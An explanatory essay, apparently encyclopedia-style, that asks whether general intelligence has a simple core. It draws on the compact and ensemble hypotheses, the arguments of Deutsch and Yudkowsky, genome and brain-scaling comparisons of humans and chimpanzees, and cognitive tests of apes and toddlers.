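# Does artificial general intelligence require a simple core?

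## The claim that general intelligence has a simple core

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in a very wide range of fields, including fields that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. Humans have far more of it than any other animal. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the same ability, though definitions differ on how broad and how able the machine must be. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about what the ability consists of. One view is that it has a simple core, a single capacity that could be described briefly and that accounts for the ability in every field. Another is that it is a large collection of specialised abilities. Some writers attribute much of the human lead to culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation inherits and adds to.

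One argument for a simple core compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are better at shipbuilding, algebra and law, which have little in common on the surface. If each relied on a separate mental organ, evolution would have had to improve many organs together in the few million years since the two lineages split. Supporters of the idea think the biological differences between the species are too small for that. A single improvement that helps with everything would explain the human advantage more simply.

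People also learn to do things they did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic. Reading, writing and mathematics arose only within the last few thousand years, arguably too recently for evolution to have produced brain regions for them, according to *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, uses such abilities to define general intelligence. Its *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defines it as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, even though natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at either.

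The arithmetic example needs qualifying, because part of our ability with numbers very probably did evolve. The philosopher Markus Pantsar distinguishes arithmetic proper, which has number words or symbols without an upper limit and rules for operating on them, from a rougher sense of quantity that infants and many animals share. With this rough sense, they can distinguish up to three or four objects exactly and estimate larger groups with growing error. The rough sense is the part that very probably evolved, while arithmetic proper is a cultural product. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* (Pantsar, 2019) points out that some peoples, such as the Pirahã and the Munduruku of the Amazon, have hardly gone beyond the rough sense. Most societies never developed it into arithmetic, though their members had the same kind of brain. This leaves unexplained why ordinary children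 can learn arithmetic once somebody teaches them.

No one in the debate thinks that human intelligence is unlimited. MIRI grants that brains are not perfectly general and that people can barely multiply smallish multi-digit numbers in their heads. Machines also vary in how many tasks they can handle. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, played nothing else, while its successor AlphaZero could also learn chess.

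### Modules and learners

The rival view divides the mind into modules. A module is a mental or computational part specialised for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or parsing sentences. Philosophers have often used the word more strictly. Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book set off the modern debate, listed nine features of a module. The most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), is that a module uses only its inputs and its own store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system has no access to what the viewer has learned.

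Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense but that reasoning was not, because anything a person knows may bear on what she ought to believe. Later writers, including Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, held that the whole mind is modular, but they had to loosen the definition of a module. Carruthers dropped the requirements that a module have a private store of information and be largely inborn. Others kept only functional specialisation. The looser definition is more useful for comparing brains with machines, but it means that a mind full of modules could have learned all of them by a single method.

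AI researchers inherited both pictures. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) took the many-specialists view. He wrote of human intelligence that “the trick is that there is no trick”, and argued that its power comes from diversity, not from a single perfect principle. Alan Turing had earlier compared a child's brain to a new notebook with mostly empty pages. The “one learning algorithm” hypothesis is a modern descendant of Turing's picture. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the hypothesis to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same architecture throughout. Chollet (2019) reviews this history in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and concludes that the human mind is probably neither a bundle of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate.

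### The compact and ensemble hypotheses

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, defines general intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where optimising means searching for good solutions. The compact hypothesis holds that some algorithms can do this for real-world problems without being assemblies of narrower algorithms. The definition requires efficiency because random search will eventually solve any problem with a finite number of candidate answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. The hypothesis is limited to real-world problems because a mathematical result, the no free lunch theorem, rules out a method that beats the others on average over all conceivable problems.

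The ensemble hypothesis holds that such algorithms are hopelessly inefficient, not broad enough, or nonexistent, and that breadth comes from combining many narrow optimisers. Each optimiser may work on several kinds of problem, and some problems may need more than one. The general part of such a mind is the procedure that looks at a few examples of a problem and then selects or makes optimisers for it. Progress means selecting and coordinating optimisers better and combining their results better. The author leans towards this hypothesis for humans, arguing that people get good at a new task by developing circuits for it, but describes the whole essay as exploratory and unconfident.

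The words “or makes” matter a great deal. A commenter on the essay objected that there are three conceivable kinds of intelligent agent, not two: one that applies a single process to every task without adapting internally, one that needs special-purpose processes but can generate them as tasks arise, and one that has a stock of special-purpose processes and can do little beyond them. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about agents that generate their own specialists, and that a fixed stock had never seemed a serious candidate because the world contains too many kinds of problem. It is therefore clearer to use “ensemble” only for a system whose breadth comes from many specialised parts working together, and “adaptable learner” for a system with one general way of learning that builds specialised skills as it needs them.

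The commenter places humans somewhere between the two, and reading shows that they are at least partly adaptable learners. Humans did not evolve to read, but *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024) describes how learning to read prompts the growth of module-like circuits at least partly dedicated to reading.

The three designs should differ in how skill in one field carries over to another. Suppose a system spends a year on chess and then turns to Go. A single-process system plays both games with the same machinery. If the year of chess has improved that machinery, for instance by making it better at foreseeing an opponent's replies, the system should be better at Go from its first game. An adaptable learner has spent the year building a skill specific to chess, so its first games of Go should be about as bad as any beginner's. But if it has also become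 better at building skills, it will improve faster than it did at chess. An ensemble with a chess specialist and nothing that suits Go will neither start out better nor improve faster.

| System | First games of Go after a year of chess | Progress at Go afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Single process | Better than without the chess | Depends on how far the shared process has improved |
| Adaptable learner | Those of a beginner | Faster, if it has become better at building skills |
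| Fixed ensemble | Those of a beginner, or worse | Little, until someone adds a suitable specialist |

This test is less clean than it looks, because part of getting good at chess is learning particular arrangements of pieces, and, as the commenter points out, that knowledge is useless in Go whatever kind of mind has it. A chess master losing her first game of Go would therefore not refute the single-process view. Another reader of the essay says that people who practise one thing don't tend to improve at unrelated things. If that is right, it counts against the single-process view much more than against the adaptable-learner view, which predicts that people will learn the new thing faster, not that they will start at a higher level.

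Skill at one game is even weaker evidence. Chollet observes that no one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, while a chess program's strength may come from the ingenuity of its programmers.

### Three senses of “simple”

The LessWrong essay uses "compact" to mean not made up of narrower problem-solvers. It distinguishes this from having a short description, which computer scientists measure by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing (its Kolmogorov complexity). AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a short description because a few lines of mathematics specify it. But the essay does not count AIXI as compact, presumably because it works by weighing every program that might describe its surroundings, and so includes every conceivable narrow problem-solver. Conversely, a single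 statistical rule with a billion fitted numbers need not contain any narrower problem-solvers, but it may have no short description.

"Simple" can also mean a small addition to something that already exists. A programmer may need only ten new lines to make a large program far more useful, but those lines do nothing on their own.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) relies on all three senses within a few sentences. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like learning systems might work, argues for a “simple(ish) core of intelligence” and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. He says that the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, which bears on whether the core is composite. He also says that the brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, which bears on the length of the core's description, and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees,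 which bears on the size of the addition. Any of these points could hold without the others. A uniform cortex might still develop specialised regions as it learns, and a small genome limits the length of the plan for a newborn's brain but not the length of a description of what an educated adult knows.

### Four claims

Much of the argument over a simple core is easier to follow when split into four claims. The unity claim is that human general ability rests on one common capacity. The small-difference claim is that this capacity is a small addition to what an ape brain already has. The short-description claim is that someone could specify the capacity briefly without starting from an ape brain. The necessity claim is that any artificial general intelligence must have such a capacity. None of these claims follows logically from the one before it, though each may seem to.

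Suppose that unity is true, and that one capacity, say for building mental models of unfamiliar situations, lies behind algebra, law and shipbuilding alike. It may still have taken thousands of separate genetic changes to produce. Or chimpanzees may have the same capacity already, and people may owe their lead to language and accumulated knowledge. The small-difference claim fails in both cases. (The g factor, which summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, does not settle the unity claim either, since it concerns differences among people and not what they have in common.)

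A small difference between ape and human brains does not guarantee that general intelligence has a short description. Apes can already see, grasp, remember places and keep track of rivals, and a modest change to their brains might put all of these abilities to new uses. An engineer who knew exactly what that change was would still have to build a system with the ape's abilities before applying it.

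The last step, from a short description to necessity, fails for a different reason. A one-page algorithm that could learn whatever people can learn would prove that one kind of general mind is possible, but not that ten thousand well-coordinated specialists could never cover the same ground. Likewise, the human species shows that its own kind of mind can exist, whatever kind that is, but not that there are no others. The LessWrong author accepts that ensembles would remain possible in a world that also allowed compact intelligence, and that human brains may be ensembles only because evolution had no path from the design it started with to a compact one. The author still treats the human case, a sample of one, as some evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, which seems fair.

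A related but weaker claim is harder to dismiss. MIRI suspects that a narrow system could in principle match human scientists in one hard science while lacking the machinery to reason about the rest, but expects engineers to find a general reasoner first because it is easier to find. This forecast about the order of inventions could be right even if the necessity claim is false.

### Why the answer matters

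Whether general intelligence has a simple core affects how suddenly AI abilities might grow. If one algorithm governs performance in every field, then improving it improves everything, including work the system was never trained for, and the gains can compound. If each field needs its own learning, the LessWrong author argues, making a system cleverer brings diminishing returns, so progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it would be considerably slower, and strongly superhuman systems might not repay their cost. Part of this argument rests on a calculation for something like betting, where each further gain in accuracy earns exponentially less. The author concedes that returns can behave quite differently in winner-takes-all competition. One reader also asked why an AI that can run in many copies should not learn all the fields in parallel. This possibility weakens the argument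 that progress would be slow if each field had to be learned separately.

Byrnes's belief in a simple core leads him to the opposite forecast. He does not expect language models, the text-trained systems that dominate current AI, to have this core. He thinks that once a new kind of system that does have it begins to look impressive, reaching superintelligence may take as little as 0–30 more person-years of research and at most two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same progress takes millions of person-years of work. He thinks the new system would work out for itself how to do industrial design or pilot a robot, without a research project to adapt it, just as humans can learn to operate a new remote-controlled robot without being bred for it.

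But an adaptable learner does work it out. The person operating the new robot starts badly and improves within hours, and she may well be developing a specialised skill in the process. Byrnes's forecast therefore allows for a mind with specialised parts, provided it can make them quickly and without help. A fixed ensemble, by contrast, can broaden only as fast as its builders add to it. This is why the commenter on LessWrong thought that, for many purposes, the important distinction is between the fixed ensemble and the other two designs.

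## What the genetic and brain differences between humans and chimpanzees show

Two well-known arguments for a simple core compare humans with chimpanzees, but they rely on different facts. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argues from how little human DNA differs from chimpanzee DNA, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues from the number of fields in which humans outperform chimpanzees.

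### Deutsch's inference from DNA

Deutsch's argument comes in the last paragraph of an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People can create new explanations, and apes cannot do so at all.
2. A species' DNA contains the information behind its inborn abilities. (Deutsch leaves this premise unstated.)
3. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ in relatively few places.
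4. So the information for how to create explanations lies in those few places.
5. So the answer cannot be all that difficult, and a single idea may be all that AI researchers lack.

It matters whether apes lack the ability entirely. If they had a weaker form of it, much of the information for it would lie in the DNA that both species share, and the genetic differences would contain only an improvement. As evidence that apes lack it, Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he interprets as showing that apes pick up useful behaviour from one another without ever understanding its purpose.

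The opening post of *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, on LessWrong, raises two objections to the unstated premise about DNA. The first is that the mother may help to shape the brain by controlling which genes are active in the foetus, and the post suggests that growing babies entirely outside the womb would settle the question. This objection is weak, because a human womb also develops from human DNA, so whatever it contributes would mostly be in the same list of differences. The second is that the cultural environment may supply part of the ability. This is more serious, because some of the information would then never have been in anyone's DNA.

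Even if all the premises are true, the last step does not follow from the one before it, because the size of a difference does not show how hard the whole ability is to specify.

### Yudkowsky's argument from many fields at once

Yudkowsky's argument needs no count of DNA letters:

1. People do better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, metalwork, mathematics, spaceflight and a great many other things.
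2. Natural selection cannot have prepared people for each of these separately. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers have an instinct for dams, while people have neither instinct and can learn to build both.
3. If these fields had no mental work in common, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for one species to lead in all of them.
4. So the fields share underlying problems, and people have something that helps with those problems.

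Yudkowsky gives the example of a ship's captain and a smith, whose work would seem quite different to an ancient Greek who knew nothing about brains. Both have to assemble large plans from smaller ones and correct their movements as they go, so a species with better brain regions for planning and for correcting movement would be better at both jobs. He calls this example a great oversimplification.

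His conclusion is more modest than Deutsch's. The "something" may include new mental procedures, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain, and he does not know how many such things there are. The argument therefore supports the unity claim only in a loose form, in which people's advantages in different fields have causes in common. (A species that passed on knowledge better would also come to lead in many fields at once.)

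The argument also does not establish when the shared machinery arose. In a published discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises Yudkowsky's position as being that something happened between the dinosaurs and some early primate or bird that let those lines gain more from larger brains. On this view, there was no giant innovation in how brains compute between chimpanzees and humans. If that is right, chimpanzees already have most of whatever the core is, and the DNA differences between the two species would reveal little about it.

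### How many differences there are

People often say that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99 percent of their DNA. More recent reports put the figure at about 85 percent. Both figures are correct because they measure different things.

The older figure comes from lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the letters that differ. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) compared about 2.4 billion letters in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* and found that 1.23 percent differed, or about 35 million single-letter differences when extended to the whole genome. The consortium found about five million places where one species has a stretch of DNA that the other lacks. Nearly all these insertions and deletions are shorter than 20 letters, but a few long ones bring the total to about 90 million letters, or 3 percent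 of the genome.

Those genomes still had gaps, mostly in repetitive regions that older methods could not read. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues filled nearly all of them for six ape species in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025). They found that between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in the genome they compared it with. For humans and chimpanzees, the unmatched share is about 13.3 percent, and adding the single-letter differences brings the total to nearly 15 percent.

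The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) uses a small example to show how the measured genetic difference depends on the counting method. In a stretch of 60 DNA letters, one letter differs and a run of nine is missing from one species. Two mutations are enough to produce this, so counting mutations gives a difference of 3.3 percent (2 out of 60), while counting letters gives 16.7 percent (10 out of 60). Biologists who want to know how closely two species are related count mutations, because losing nine letters at once is a single event.

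Counting every unmatched letter also gives odd results within a species. The Panda's Thumb reports that, by this method, chimpanzees differ from one another by 8.8 percent and gorillas by 13.8 percent. Two gorillas can therefore differ more in their DNA than a human and a chimpanzee do, though nobody thinks the gorillas' minds differ more. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that software still has trouble aligning repetitive sequences, so some of the unmatched DNA may not reflect real differences.

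### An upper bound in megabytes

The relevant quantity for Deutsch's argument is the amount of information needed to turn a chimpanzee's genome into a human's. This can be measured by how large a file of changes would have to be if a computer already held the chimpanzee's genome.

DNA has four letters, so each takes two bits to store, and a human genome of 3.1 billion letters takes about 775 megabytes. For every single-letter difference, the file must record a position and a new letter. The differences are 88 letters apart on average, so recording the distance from one to the next takes about eight bits, and the new letter takes two more. For the unmatched 13.3 percent, the crudest method is to write out every letter.

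| What the file records | Number | Bits for each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-letter differences | 35 million | about 10 | 44 MB |
| Human DNA without a one-to-one match | 410 million letters | 2 | 103 MB |
| Total | | | about 150 MB |
| Only the single-letter differences in functional DNA | up to 3 million | about 13 | about 5 MB |

The total of 150 megabytes is far too high. Much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats and duplicates, and an instruction to copy a stretch again is much shorter than the stretch itself. A reader of *Human and chimp genome comparison* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) proposed compressing the two genomes separately and then together, which would account for this repetition. The total also includes mutations in the chimpanzee lineage, which are about half of them.

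More importantly, most of the differences don't affect the mind, and probably have no effect at all. The biochemist Laurence Moran shows this with a calculation in *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (Sandwalk, 2025). He starts from about 44 million single-letter differences, or 22 million for each species since the split. A child has about 100 new mutations, most of them harmless, and by chance some harmless mutations eventually spread to the whole species. If 100 of them do so per generation, 22 million take 220,000 generations, or about six million years, which is roughly how long ago the two lines separated.

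The match is closer than it should be, because a child's 100 mutations are spread over two copies of the genome. The rate for each copy should be about 50, which doubles the estimated time. Some of the differences are also older than the split, since the ancestral population was already varied. Even so, chance alone produces tens of millions of differences. Their number mostly reflects how long ago the species separated, and chimpanzees have been accumulating them as long as people have. The 2005 consortium also attributed most of the differences to chance, with a minority being functionally important.

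Science News' *Chimps to People* reports that as many as 3 million of the differing letters lie in genes or other functional DNA. Listing them would take about 5 megabytes, somewhat more than the plain text of the Bible. Many of these can have little to do with thinking. *Why Evolution Is True* notes that the genes that differ most between ape species include those for antibodies and other parts of the immune system. The proteins themselves have barely changed. The consortium found that 29 percent were identical in the two species and that a typical one differed in two of its building blocks.

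A small number of changes can still have large effects, so the number of changed DNA letters is a poor guide to how much they matter. Most of the differences lie outside the genes, where some stretches of DNA act as switches that control when and where genes are active. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* quotes several geneticists who think that small changes to these switches can greatly alter an animal. In *What ape genomes are teaching us*, Evan Eichler, a senior member of the 2025 team, says he suspects that new genes and rearranged DNA played a bigger part than biologists had assumed.

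### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Yoo and colleagues list several human-only genes that other researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex. The best understood is ARHGAP11B, which began as a partial copy of an older gene after the split from chimpanzees. Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden added it to the brains of mouse embryos, which normally lack it. The embryos made more of the stem cells that produce cortical neurons, and in some of them the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Later the group and its Japanese colleagues put the gene into marmoset foetuses, whose cortex grew larger and more folded. The gene's effect on these stem cells depends on a change to a single DNA letter.

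NOTCH2NL, another gene on the list, seems to delay when stem cells turn into neurons. When David Haussler's group in Santa Cruz deleted it from human stem cells and grew the cells into small lumps of cortex-like tissue, they turned into neurons too early. The delay lets each stem cell divide more times first, and so produce more neurons.

These experiments show that small genetic changes can enlarge the cortex, but not that a larger cortex makes an animal more intelligent. The marmoset experiment ended before birth, so it could not test this. Genes of this kind have also disappointed biologists before. Biologists once promoted FOXP2 as the gene that let people speak, partly because it seemed to have evolved unusually fast in humans. *Why Evolution Is True* recounts that the fast evolution turned out to be an artefact and that the gene has many other functions.

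Two other proposals also concern brain growth. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that primate brains grew as their genomes gained copies of one short protein segment. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast foetal brain growth that continues into early infancy because the activity of a few regulatory genes changed. Neither proposal involves a new kind of circuit for thinking.

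### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and an adult human's 1,300 to 1,400. Weight is a poor measure of what a brain can do because neurons are much more tightly packed in some animals than in others, so the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators counted brain cells instead.

*Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007) reports that primate brain mass grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. In rodents, brain mass grows faster than the number of neurons, and Azevedo (2009) took this to suggest that the neurons get bigger. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.1 in primates and 1.6 in rodents.

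If the number of neurons triples, a primate brain becomes about 3.3 times as heavy (3^1.1), while a rodent brain becomes about 5.8 times as heavy (3^1.6). Starting from a chimpanzee's 400-gram brain, the primate rule gives about 1,340 grams, which is the weight of a human brain. The rodent rule would give more than 2,300 grams.

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, about 86 billion compared with about 30 billion, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives the same ratio for orangutans. If the ratio is similar for chimpanzees, then a human brain weighs what an ape's brain would weigh if it had three times as many neurons.

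Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. The resemblance extends beyond weight to the volume of the cortex and the ratio of its neurons to those in the rest of the brain, both of which are what one would expect for a primate with that many cortical neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain is remarkable among primates for its total number of neurons, and suggests that our ancestors overcame a limit on energy that still restrains other apes. A gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day, and cooking may have freed people from such a schedule. If so, the decisive change may have had more to do with diet than with a new way of thinking.

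Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggest that the great apes may have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains. An older view held that the human brain was about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, because gorillas are at least as large as people and have much smaller brains.

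The total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, in elephants perhaps especially of the trunk. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's, though it weighs half as much.

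Some evidence suggests that the human brain also has different proportions. Older figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* put the prefrontal cortex, the front part that matters for planning, at nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. But Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports that Herculano-Houzel's team counted neurons and found no larger share of them in the human prefrontal region. Both findings could be true, since a region can take up more of the cortex without containing a larger share of its neurons.

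Differences among people also suggest that brain size only partly explains mental ability. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman puts the correlation between brain volume and measured mental ability at 0.3 to 0.4. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in ability associated with volume, about 9 to 16 percent. Shulman mentions curiosity, the length of childhood and the motivation to follow long chains of thought as other possible sources of genetic differences in ability. However, human brains differ far less in size from one another than from chimpanzee brains, so the correlation among people cannot show how much tripling brain size would affect ability.

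### Does a small difference mean a short description?

Description length, measured as Kolmogorov complexity (K for short), makes it possible to test Deutsch's last step. Write K(human given chimp) for the length of the shortest program that produces a human genome when it already has a chimpanzee's to work from. Then, apart from a small correction,

K(human) ≤ K(chimp) + K(human given chimp).

This is because one can produce the human genome by producing the chimpanzee's and then applying the changes. The file of changes estimated above puts K(human given chimp) at no more than about 150 megabytes, but it gives no information about K(chimp). With the chimpanzee genome written out in full, the right-hand side comes to about 925 megabytes, more than the 775 needed to write out the human genome directly.

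A small difference between two things doesn't show that either is simple. As an extreme example, suppose two files of a billion random bits are identical except for one bit. About 30 bits are enough to turn one file into the other, since they only have to give the position of that bit. But neither file has a description much shorter than a billion bits.

Deutsch could reply that he is interested in one ability, not the whole genome. His inference would then work if the human changes contained a complete mechanism for creating explanations that could run without the rest of an ape's brain. The description of that mechanism would be no longer than the 5-megabyte file of changes, but a file that size can hold much more than a single idea.

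But the genetic changes between chimpanzees and humans may not contain a complete mechanism for intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines that intelligence needs four components, A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have all but D. Adding D would then make a chimpanzee intelligent, even though D does nothing by itself. Alternatively, the changes may add no new component and only make more of what was already there. An instruction to grow the cortex for longer could be very short, however complicated the cortex is.

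The evidence from brains fits this last possibility best. It supports the small-difference claim fairly well. A larger cortex might help with many fields at once, which could also explain Yudkowsky's observation. But the evidence does not support the short-description claim. It also does not settle the unity claim, because a cortex full of specialised modules could also have grown.

The human genome on its own supports the short-description claim better than the comparison with chimpanzees does. The Why Evolution Is True reader who proposed compressing the two genomes puts genes at 1.5 percent of the human genome and regulatory DNA at about 5 percent. Together they would take about 50 megabytes to store, and they contain most of the inherited plan for a whole person, including the brain. However, the plan works only inside a living cell and relies heavily on the cell's chemistry, for which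 a programmer would have to supply a substitute. The resulting brain also needs years of experience.

### Nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee

In practical terms, the objection is that engineers cannot use the last step from ape to human if they cannot take the earlier ones. Critics of Deutsch's essay pointed out that computers had become good at things that people find hard and chimpanzees find impossible, such as chess and long calculations, but still struggled with things any dog can do. One commenter argued that AI systems already had enough of what separates people from apes, and that adding what apes have would produce strong AI.

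Deutsch's defenders replied that he never proposed to find the design of an AGI by studying chimpanzee DNA. They understood him to mean that humans and chimpanzees seem to think in broadly similar ways, so not much further insight may be needed. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the difference is small, but it implies that the insight is needed in addition to whatever it takes to build a chimpanzee.

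Even with this concession, a sudden advance is possible. If engineers built an AI with the abilities of an ape, the step from there to general intelligence might be short, and they might get little warning of it. In the scenario Yudkowsky allows for, a chimpanzee-level AI would have little commercial value, and once a system could think in a fully general way, its progress would compound very quickly.

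Cotra found this hard to reconcile with his account of evolution. If the important innovation came long before the first humans, she asked, why would its counterpart in AI still be in the future? That counterpart might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the method of training them by tracing errors back through their connections. If so, AI researchers made the discovery decades ago, and much of the remaining work was building larger systems.

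## How apes compare with children in tests, and what culture explains

Psychologists have given apes and small children the same problems. In the best-known comparison, two-year-olds were no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but far better at learning from other people. If a human brain is roughly an ape brain with three times as many neurons, one would instead expect people to outdo apes at every kind of mental task, and from an early age.

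### Sixteen tasks for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) set out to test two explanations of the human lead over apes. The general intelligence hypothesis is that bigger brains let people remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead, whatever the subject. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people have a special set of social skills, such as copying others and working out what they intend, which appear early and let children learn everything else their group knows. For children too young for school, the general hypothesis predicts about as large a lead over apes in physical tasks as in social ones, while the cultural hypothesis predicts a lead only in social tasks.

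The experiment, published as *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees from two African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre on Borneo and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. None of them had seen the tests before. Ten of the 16 tasks were physical, such as tracking a reward as it was moved, or telling from a noise where food was hidden. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or guessing what a person was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, spread over several days.

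| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Judging what others see or intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The tie between apes and children on physical tasks is some evidence against the claim that intelligence is a single capacity. A capacity that helps with everything should help a toddler track a hidden reward as much as it helps her copy an adult, but the children's advantage seems to begin with social learning.

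The averages make the contrast look sharper than it was, however. In the physical half, chimpanzees did much better than children at fetching a reward with a stick (74 percent against 23), but that task had only one trial. Children did better at the three other tasks about causes. Without the stick task, the physical averages are about 73 percent for children and 67 for chimpanzees. The social average also depends heavily on one task, learning by watching, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. Guessing also narrowed the gap in the physical scores, because anyone choosing between two or three hiding places will be right a half or a third of the time by luck. Far fewer of the social tasks allowed this. The children were probably somewhat ahead in both halves, and further ahead in the social one.

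Because the children did better than the apes on causes, Herrmann and colleagues raised the possibility that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, whether the cause is food rattling in a container or an intention in somebody's head. That would be one capacity with very wide uses, as the unity claim requires. They thought it plausible that the ability evolved for understanding other people and only later extended to objects.

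### Objections to the comparison

The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* that humans had tested both groups, so the apes, unlike the toddlers, had to learn from another species. In a letter responding to the study, de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) added that apes learn socially from a person they have bonded with or a familiar ape.

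Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) attack such research more broadly in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. They liken it to early intelligence testing in the US Army, where recruits with more schooling scored higher and the testers attributed the differences to inborn ability. In their view, Herrmann's experiment and eight others compared apes with children who differed from them in species as well as in test setting, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and, in nearly every case, age.

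Herrmann's team put the children behind a Plexiglas window, which weakens the objection by Leavens and colleagues that only the apes had to work through a cage. The difference in experience is a more serious problem, because the children had spent their lives among people who pointed things out to them and most of the apes had not. In an older experiment on pointing, the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children, but this did not show in the average for all the apes.

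Small details of procedure can also affect the results. One team placed infants less than two metres from toys and apes six metres from food, and concluded that infants will gesture towards something from a distance while apes will not. When Leavens and his collaborators offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances closer to those used for the infants, about half of the chimpanzees communicated from where they were, as had about half of the infants.

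Tomasello and Call (2008), two members of Herrmann's team, defended this kind of research against similar criticism. They argued that experimenters had controlled for most of the supposed flaws, and that nobody had shown captive apes to have fewer mental skills than wild ones. They said apes raised by people seem to have more. But if being raised by people improves an ape's scores, then tests of other apes don't show all that apes can do. In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026), one of whom studies wild apes and the other captive ones, agree that nobody should treat results from traumatised or deprived animals as the upper limit of ape ability.

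Results from other species raise a different doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also scored much like apes, except on spatial tasks. If the tests barely separate chimpanzees from macaques or ravens, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their general abilities are equal.

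The tests also measured what each participant could do at the time, not how fast they could learn. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their learning ahead of them. If the children had a better general ability to learn, it might show up mainly in the years after the test.

### Ayumu and the practised students

A chimpanzee called Ayumu once seemed to have a better memory than people, which would be surprising if humans simply have more of every mental ability. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught him and five other chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the key test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. Guessing would succeed on average once in 120 tries.

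The shortest exposure was 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen. Ayumu still got about 79 percent of trials right, almost as many as with longer exposures. Nine university students did worse as the exposure got shorter, and none came close to him at 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, did worse than the students' average.

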